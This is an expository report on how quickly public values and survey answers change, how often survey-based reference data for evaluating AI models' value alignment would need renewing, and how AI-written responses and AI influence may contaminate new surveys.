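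Most of the 183 items that Kiley and Vaisey examined showed lasting change in less than 1% of adults, and none showed it in more than 5%. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, found similar results with a different statistical method. A model of settled dispositions fitted the data better in 71% of 536 tests and a model of active updating in 16%, with the rest unclear. Questions about social trust were among the most settled, with 91% of tests favoring settled dispositions. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments with chatbots, where most effects faded within months.

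The evidence is weaker on how fast a whole country's values can change. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift changes the constant *α* in the equation but not *φ*. Small shifts also add up to five points in a decade if 1% of adults change their answer in the same direction every two years.

Other researchers have found more change in adults. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer-running panels that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers focusing on whether people change rather than how much.

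Gay rights were the clearest exception to the pattern of settled views. Responses to all six GSS items on the subject showed people updating their views, in years when Barack Obama and several leading Republicans came out in favour of gay marriage. Support for legal marijuana was also changing, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to younger generations replacing older ones.

As younger generations replace older ones, a survey goes out of date slowly and in a partly predictable way, because it already includes the answers of the youngest adults. It can go out of date within a few years if many people change their minds, and the old data contain no sign of that change.

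### Slow and fast questions

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest measure of how much answers change over time. It takes 408 questions from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme, a similar long-running project, and compares the oldest and newest answers in each of 72 countries. It reports the difference between them as a Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

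| Distance between oldest and newest reading | Share of 10,360 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 25% |
| Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 53% |
| From 0.10 to 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.20 or more | 4% |

Nearly four in five comparisons therefore showed a change of less than ten points, the threshold suggested earlier for reviewing a model. But the time between readings ranges from a few years to more than two decades, so the table doesn't give an annual rate. Some of the smaller differences are also due to sampling error.

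Answers to some questions changed very fast. In 2010, 46.5% of French respondents agreed that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. By 2020 only 17.4% did, a fall of almost three points a year. In Bangladesh, the share of respondents who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, or 1.4 points a year.

The most common answer in Bangladesh was still "very bad", and the most common answer also stayed the same in 68% of the comparisons that Saha and colleagues classed as shifted. A developer who checks only whether a model gives the most common answer could easily conclude that an old survey is still current.

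Answers to the same question can change slowly in one country and quickly in another. Between 2000 and about 2020, the share of Canadians in the World Values Survey who named responsibility as an important quality in children fell from 53% to 47%, about 0.3 percentage points a year. In Hong Kong it rose from 19% to 52%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

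Daryani and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that values have diverged between countries over the past four decades. In WVS data from 76 countries, the spread between national averages on attitudes to homosexuality more than doubled between 1981 and 2022. Rich Western countries moved away from most of the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. The divergence has slowed since the 2000s. Even so, researchers can't update an old survey result from Pakistan by assuming that attitudes there changed as they did in Australia.

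Extending a country's past trend to estimate its later values is risky too. Daryani and colleagues traced 40 countries across the World Values Survey cultural map from about 1999 to 2023. Ten moved in a clear direction, six reversed direction and four hardly moved. The paths of the other 20 were too uncertain to classify.

Judgments of everyday behaviour also change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covers 150 such norms. If norms keep becoming more permissive, the rules that American crowd workers wrote for Social Chemistry 101 in 2020 will gradually look too strict.

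### Greece in 2017 and 2025

Greece's results are among the first national results published from the eighth wave of the World Values Survey. The research organisation diaNEOsis, which also ran the 2017 survey, published an English summary of them in April 2026. The results come from 1,200 people surveyed by interviewers and through an online panel between 17 March and 2 April 2025.

| Question | Change from 2017 to 2025 |
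|---|---|
| Trusts the European Union | +25 points |
| Trusts parliament | +15 points |
| Would not want homosexual neighbours | −14 points, to 19% |
| Men should have priority when jobs are scarce | −10 points, to 27% |
| Approves of a strong leader free of parliament and elections | +9 points, to 18% |
| Approves of military government | +9 points, to 15% |
| University matters more for a boy than a girl | +8 points, to 16% |
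| Democracy is a good way of governing | −7 points, to about 90% |
| Most people can be trusted | +6 points, to 14% |
| Importance of God, out of 10 | −1.1, to 7.0 |

Greece was still in its debt crisis in 2017, and diaNEOsis thinks the recovery probably explains the rise in trust in the EU. The country has since been through a pandemic, a sharp rise in the cost of living and a change of government. Some of the change in answers about homosexuality and religion may also be a mode effect.

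Greeks became more accepting of homosexuality and less religious, but also more favourable to strongman leaders and military rule. Trust in parliament rose, trust in the army, the universities, the Church and the courts fell, and happiness hardly changed.

A model that exactly matched Greek survey answers from 2017 and never changed would now be off by more than ten points on questions about the EU, parliament and homosexual neighbours. It would be off by six points on trust in other people, which is less than the possible survey error for that question.

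### When the question wears out

In Greece, the balance between left and right barely moved, but the share of people who declined to place themselves on that scale rose from 1.2% to 11.2%. diaNEOsis suggests that some Greeks may be rejecting the scale itself. If so, the question is becoming less useful even though the average answer has barely changed.

A survey question can also stop being useful when almost everyone agrees on the answer. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the GSS dropped the question. *You Would Choose Now* explains why such questions become hard to use. In 2010, fewer than 4% of respondents said they would not vote for a Black presidential candidate. If 1% of all respondents misunderstood the question or had their answer recorded wrongly, mistakes would make up about a quarter of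 that group. A dated question may also annoy people and affect how they answer the rest of the survey.

In other cases the wording of a question stays the same but refers to something new. Confidence in the executive branch of the American government had a *φ* of 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel, during which Obama replaced George W. Bush, and 0.57 in the 2010–2014 panel, when Obama was president throughout. People in the first panel may have changed their answers because the president changed, without changing their standards for judging one. Pew's questions about foreign leaders have the same problem, and views of a foreign country can change with its government.

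Survey teams replace many questions, which limits how far back a comparison can go. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found 144 suitable opinion questions in wave 7 of the WVS. Only 75 opinion questions appeared in all of waves 5 to 7, and only 48 in all of waves 4 to 7.

Even a small change to a survey question can affect the results. WVS respondents choose up to five important qualities for children from a list, which grew from ten to eleven qualities in wave 7. This lowered the maximum average share of respondents choosing each quality from 50% to about 45%, so some qualities may have lost support only because the list was longer.

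The old questionnaires also leave out some questions about AI. Few people before 2022 had reason to ask the public how a chatbot should treat a lonely user or when it should refuse a request. These questions therefore have no earlier answers to use as a reference point, even if opinion on them changes slowly from now on.

### Whether models keep up with the public

Liu and colleagues used the 75 shared questions to test which period's opinions the models match most closely. They asked models to state a percentage for each answer option and compared the results with WVS answers from 2005-2009, 2010-2014 and 2017-2022. They scored alignment as Santurkar and colleagues did. In the trends they show for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both models align most closely with the latest wave.

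The comparison covers only countries that the models already matched fairly well. For each country, Liu and colleagues calculated how close its answers were to the average of all countries' answers. They kept the country if the model's score was within 0.02 of that figure, a limit they set so that at least five countries would qualify. If they used wave 7 scores to select countries, as their account suggests, the selection may have favoured wave 7.

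Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that the people who rate models' replies during training have current opinions, and the other is that the growth of social media has given models more text from recent years to learn from. Neither explanation requires a model to follow changes in public opinion.

A model could be closest to the latest survey wave without having any information about dates. Suppose it always gives 85% approval of homosexuality, while public approval rises from 50% to 60% to 70% over three waves. The gap falls from 35 points to 25 to 15 because public opinion has moved towards the model's answer. To show that models follow changes in public opinion, researchers would need to compare successive versions of a model with successive surveys, including on questions where a trend in opinion reversed. The Greek shift towards support for strong leaders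 would be a good test, since a model that had merely become more liberal would move in the opposite direction.

A model that learns from recent text can also seem to track public opinion for a while, because people write down some of what they think. Its values diverge from the public's when only the people who write online change their views, or when only everyone else does.

Models' answers favour recent surveys less strongly in studies that name the country. When Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict a country's answers without giving a year, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46% to 48% of cases. Daryani and colleagues found, like Liu and colleagues, that the latest wave fitted best on average, but it was the best match for only 36% to 57% of countries, depending on the model.

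Models also describe change poorly when researchers name the years. Saha and colleagues compared predictions for two years between which opinion had shifted, and in 80% to 87% of cases both predictions were closer to the same year's survey. In Daryani and colleagues' study, the four models reproduced a country's reversal in only four of 24 attempts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models did not follow yearly changes in computer security practitioners' answers.

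### What could last for decades

The importance of family is a good candidate for a reference point that lasts for decades, because almost everyone already agrees on it and agreement has little room to rise. The same goes for the wrongness of theft and violence in countries where nearly everyone condemns them. These items would reveal a model that had gone badly wrong, but they can't show a subtle shift. Answers about general trust could also remain usable for decades in many countries, because adults' answers are settled and often drift by less than the survey's own error.

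Religious belief, views on gender roles and the qualities people want in children probably change at a moderate rate. They shift gradually as younger generations replace older ones, and a survey result might stay usable for about a decade. But Hong Kong's answers about responsibility show that even these values need to be checked country by country.

Survey answers about the acceptance of homosexuality can go out of date within a few years where public debate is changing minds, as in the United States around 2010. Answers about trust in particular institutions and about the environment can go out of date as quickly. Opinions of governments, leaders and foreign countries go out of date fastest, since an election can make last year's answers obsolete at once.

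## How often the data would need renewal, and whether new data can be free of AI

If opinion on a question moves at a steady pace, the time before a reading needs replacing is:

renewal interval = tolerated error / change per year

Suppose a developer can accept an error of five points in the reference data. An answer that moves by 0.3 points a year, like Canadians' views on teaching children responsibility, takes about 17 years to move that far. An answer that moves by two points a year, roughly the pace of Greek trust in parliament, takes two and a half years.

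Surveying again much sooner achieves little, because sampling error hides small changes. With an effective sample of 1,200 people at each date and a share near one half, the margin of error on the difference between two readings is:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,200 + 0.25/1,200) = 0.04, or four points

The slow answer takes 13 years to move by four points, and the fast one takes two years. A two-point tolerance would be too small to use with samples of 1,200, since detecting a two-point change requires about 4,800 people at each date. Even when opinion has moved by the full five points, two samples of 1,200 will show a statistically significant change only about 69% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 1,570 people at each date.

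The yearly rate of change is also uncertain. Two surveys of 1,200 people each, taken ten years apart, measure it only to within 0.4 percentage points a year. If the measured rate is 0.3, the true rate could be zero, or it could be 0.7, which would cut the renewal interval from 17 years to seven. Opinion also doesn't always change steadily, and can shift suddenly after elections.

Publication delays shorten the interval further. Researchers keep using one survey's results until the next survey's are published, so the results can get as old as the gap between surveys plus the publication delay. The last row of the table assumes a two-year delay.

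| | Answer moving 0.3 points a year | Answer moving 2 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move five points | 16.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Time until samples of 1,200 can detect the change | 13.3 years | 2 years |
| Longest acceptable gap between surveys | 14.7 years | 6 months |

For the fast answer, the developer would need a new survey every six months, but could not expect two consecutive surveys of this size to differ by more than they would by chance.

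### What the timetables allow

WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* describes a five-year cycle, but the gaps vary by country. Britain's last survey was in 2022 and its next is in 2026, while Greece went eight years between surveys, from 2017 to 2025. Over eight years, the slow-changing answer moves by 2.4 points and the fast-changing one by 16. The WVS therefore runs more often than needed for questions whose answers change slowly, but far too rarely for those whose answers change quickly.

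Wave 8 of the World Values Survey (WVS) runs from 2024 to 2026. In Europe, the first country began interviewing in December 2025 and others followed during 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. Under an agreement between the two projects, a country can give one project's questionnaire to half its sample and the other's to the rest, with at least 1,200 people in each half, so at least 2,400 people answer the shared questions. When their answers are compared with those from an older survey of 1,200 people, the larger sample reduces the margin of error on the change from four percentage points to about 3.5.

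Survey data can take years to publish. According to *EVS Data Downloads and Bibliography Report 2018-2025* (Quandt, Solanes and Beck, 2026), fieldwork for the previous European wave began in September 2017, the first partial file came out in December 2018 and the final one in May 2022. The joint file with the WVS was last updated in June 2024. GESIS's *ISSP 2025* schedules the final data from the 2025 module of the International Social Survey Programme for August 2027. Pew is much faster, and published results in June 2026 from a survey it had run that February.

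In May 2026, more than two years after wave 8 of the World Values Survey began, the survey's news page listed no release of the wave's data. Some national teams had already published material themselves, including the Greek results in April and the make-up of the Indonesian sample of 2,306 people. Women are 59% of the Indonesian sample, so its answers will need weighting before anyone compares a model with them.

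The World Values Survey's Greek questionnaire for wave 8 (2025) repeats many of the old questions, including those on trust, family and unwelcome neighbours. It also has a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Interviewers can record that someone has never heard of AI, but they don't read out that option. The answers are a poor measure of how much each person uses AI, since a daily user may well think it is bad for humanity.

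National teams mostly have to find their own money. Under the agreement between the two projects, their teams in the same European country are not to apply to the same funding agency between 2025 and 2027. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a £1 million grant from a public research council for the British survey of 2026. The University of Michigan's proposal, *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey*, seeks support for a sample of 2,500 American adults.

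At these prices, nobody is likely to pay for a full wave every year. It makes more sense to leave questions whose answers change slowly to the WVS, and to put a handful whose answers change quickly on a panel that already runs every month, like Pew's. Few countries have such a panel, though, so this would mostly help in rich ones.

### AI-written answers and AI-influenced opinions

A new survey would be current, but unlike the old data, it can't be assumed to be free of AI influence. In February 2026, 52% of Americans said they had used a major AI platform in the past week, according to SSRS's *More than half of Americans use AI chat weekly* (2026).

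Survey teams should try to remove answers written by a chatbot, but they should keep answers from people whose opinions were influenced by one. If a woman came to support a policy after discussing it with a chatbot, her support is still her real opinion, and removing it would make the survey less accurate about what the public thinks now.

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes using a chatbot, whether for some help or for the whole task, from "spillover". In spillover, AI has changed how people behave even when they answer without it. This can reach people who never use a chatbot, for example through changes in what others consider acceptable.

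It isn't always clear whether using AI contaminates a survey answer. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the question of when consulting AI should count as part of how people normally respond. Someone who asks a chatbot about a policy before answering a survey may do the same before voting, in which case her unaided answer might predict her vote less well than her aided one.

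AI-written answers are especially harmful when researchers use a survey to judge AI models. Let *h* be the share of real people who approve of something, *a* the share of AI-written answers that approve, and *c* the share of all answers that AI wrote. The survey then reports:

(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *a*

Suppose 60% of people approve of an action, but AI wrote a fifth of the survey answers, and 90% of those approve. The survey result is then 66%. A model that also approves 90% of the time appears to be 24 points from the public instead of 30. If an earlier survey found 60% approval, the public appears to have moved six points towards the model, even though opinion hasn't changed.

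### How common AI-written answers are

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI program could complete online surveys while posing as a person. It kept a consistent identity and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

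Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The number is small partly because the election was close, though Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) presents it as a sign of how high the stakes are. Adding 52 fake "yes" answers to 1,200 real ones that split evenly would raise the share saying yes by about two points, which is less than the sampling error.

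Westwood's result shows that such fraud is possible, but not that it is common. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues point out that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months on a platform that monitors its members. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't check the results. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

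Estimates of how often survey answers come from AI vary widely. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested respondents on seven platforms and compared them with people who answered in person. Between 6% and 41% of the online respondents failed at least one test for AI. Some of those who failed were probably people who broke the rules in other ways, such as by looking up answers.

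Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text probably not written by a person. Westwood noted Prolific's financial interest and said that outsiders couldn't check its detection tool.

Self-reports give higher figures, at least for open-ended questions. About a third of Prolific users said they had used AI to answer such questions (Zulkey, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, 2024).

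| Who answered | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People answering in person | Failed a test for AI | 2.4% |
| Prolific | Failed a test for AI | 6% |
| Qualtrics panel | Failed a test for AI | 20% |
| Mechanical Turk | Failed a test for AI | 41% |
| 12 companies, Prolific-funded study | Text probably not written by a person | under 1% |
| Mechanical Turk, Prolific-funded study | Response possibly completed by a chatbot | 16% |
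| Prolific, pilot study by Rilla and colleagues | Copied or pasted text | 45% |
| Prolific | Said they had used AI for open-ended questions | about a third |

The Prolific figures range from 6% to 45% because they measure different things. Someone who pastes in a paragraph may have written it elsewhere, and someone who once used AI to improve a sentence may still have given only their own opinions.

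Value surveys mostly ask people to choose from fixed options, so respondents have less reason to use AI. Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, suggest that people turn to AI to avoid the burden of writing an answer, which ticking a box doesn't impose. But fixed options also leave no text to examine for signs of AI use. Their method correctly identified between 97% and 100% of AI-written answers to open questions, but they had not yet tried it on closed ones.

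Asking people not to use AI seems to help only a little. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends such instructions but found that they made less difference than some other factors. Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to.

Mechanical Turk stands out for AI-written answers in both studies that tested it, which is a problem for repeating ETHICS or *Scruples*, since both relied on workers there. If AI now writes even 16% of the answers, the new data would partly measure the models' judgments. According to Zhang and colleagues, the site also stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so a team starting now would need to find workers elsewhere.

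### Interviewers and postal addresses

An interviewer in the room is the best protection against AI-written answers. The WVS still interviews people at home in Indonesia and many other countries. But the European Social Survey will stop using interviewers from 2027, and Höhne and colleagues describe a broader shift from interviews to cheaper web surveys, where nobody watches how people answer. This shift is happening while it is becoming easy to have AI fill in a survey.

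Bringing interviewers back everywhere would be expensive, and people would again exaggerate things like churchgoing to them. A cheaper option is to interview a small sample alongside the web survey in every round. If web answers moved towards typical chatbot answers while interview answers stayed the same, AI-written answers would be one likely cause.

Recruiting people by post protects against large-scale fraud. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, explains in a *Q&A* that nobody can volunteer for the center's panel or hold several accounts. Members take fewer than two surveys a month, for about $11 each, so a cheat using AI could earn at most $22 a month. On open platforms, someone with five fake accounts could in theory make $30,000.

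This removes the financial reason to cheat, but panel members may still be tempted to save effort. Kennedy acknowledges that they could use AI to answer. Buskirk (2026), in *Let's Not Leave Probability Panels to Chance!*, considers it an open question whether ordinary panel members would use programs like Westwood's.

Dutwin (2026), in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, goes further and calls surveys that recruit this way "inoculated against fraud". That seems too strong, because a verified address shows where the invitation went but not who or what filled in the form. In Germany, the wrong member of the household completed hundreds of European Social Survey questionnaires. Dutwin also runs a panel that competes with the open platforms. His claim that most survey fraud still comes from people, many of them low-paid workers answering in bulk, seems better supported.

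Some companies now sell AI-simulated respondents, or a mix of simulated and real ones, for much less than a probability sample costs. Comparing a model with such data would be close to comparing it with itself. A task force of the American pollsters' association wants survey reports to state how many respondents were human (*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), and anyone choosing a new reference dataset should insist on that number.

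### Designs that connect old and new readings

Researchers can't attribute a change in answers to AI just by repeating the same questions with new people, as the World Values Survey does, because younger generations, wars, prices and new governments also affect the answers.

Interviewing the same people before and after 2022 removes generational change from the comparison. According to Boukes, in *World Value Survey*, the Dutch WVS panel allows comparisons of the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. Interviewing the same people also measures change more precisely than asking new people each time. If 1,200 people are interviewed at each of two dates and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the change falls from 4 percentage points to 2.8.

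The 2012 interviews show how fast these people's views were changing before chatbots. Suppose approval of some practice rose from 50% in 2012 to 54% in 2020 and 63% in 2026. At the earlier pace it would have reached 57%, so the earlier trend doesn't explain the other six points. AI could explain them, but so could the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The participants are also 14 years older, and those who dropped out may have changed differently. With only one interview after 2022, nobody can tell whether a new answer will last.

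Recording how much each person uses AI would narrow this down. Pew asked 5,119 members of its panel about AI in February 2026 (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). For members who joined before 2022, Pew could link records of AI use to their earlier answers and compare how much users and non-users have changed since.

Suppose approval rose by 12 points among daily users of AI and by six among people who never use it. AI accounts for the extra six points only if the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That is doubtful, because people who adopt new technology early probably differ in other ways too. The Dutch panel allows a partial check if its 2026 interviews record AI use. If approval was already rising faster between 2012 and 2020 among the people who later became daily users, AI can't be the whole reason for the gap.

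Sample size is a harder problem to solve. If 600 people use AI and 600 don't, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' changes is eight points if new people are surveyed at each date, or just under six if the same people are surveyed again and their answers at the two dates have a correlation of 0.5. Both margins are far too wide to detect a shift as small as the one point measured after eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion.

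Groups with little exposure to AI, such as people without internet access or in countries where few use chatbots, could serve as a comparison. They would help most if researchers had measured their opinions before 2022 and found them changing at the same pace as everyone else's. But such groups are shrinking, and those that remain are increasingly unusual. The comparison would also miss any AI influence that reaches these groups through other people.

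Withholding some questions and answers from publication guards against contamination but does not address AI's effect on people. The European Values Study set a precedent by releasing a file of sensitive data only under contract. Quandt and colleagues count 28 downloads of that file between 2018 and 2025, compared with 17,962 of the main file.

Keeping the data secret permanently would conflict with the WVS's commitment to free and open data. A delay would be easier to accept, and slow publication already provides one. A national team could use that time to test current models on its unreleased wave 8 results.
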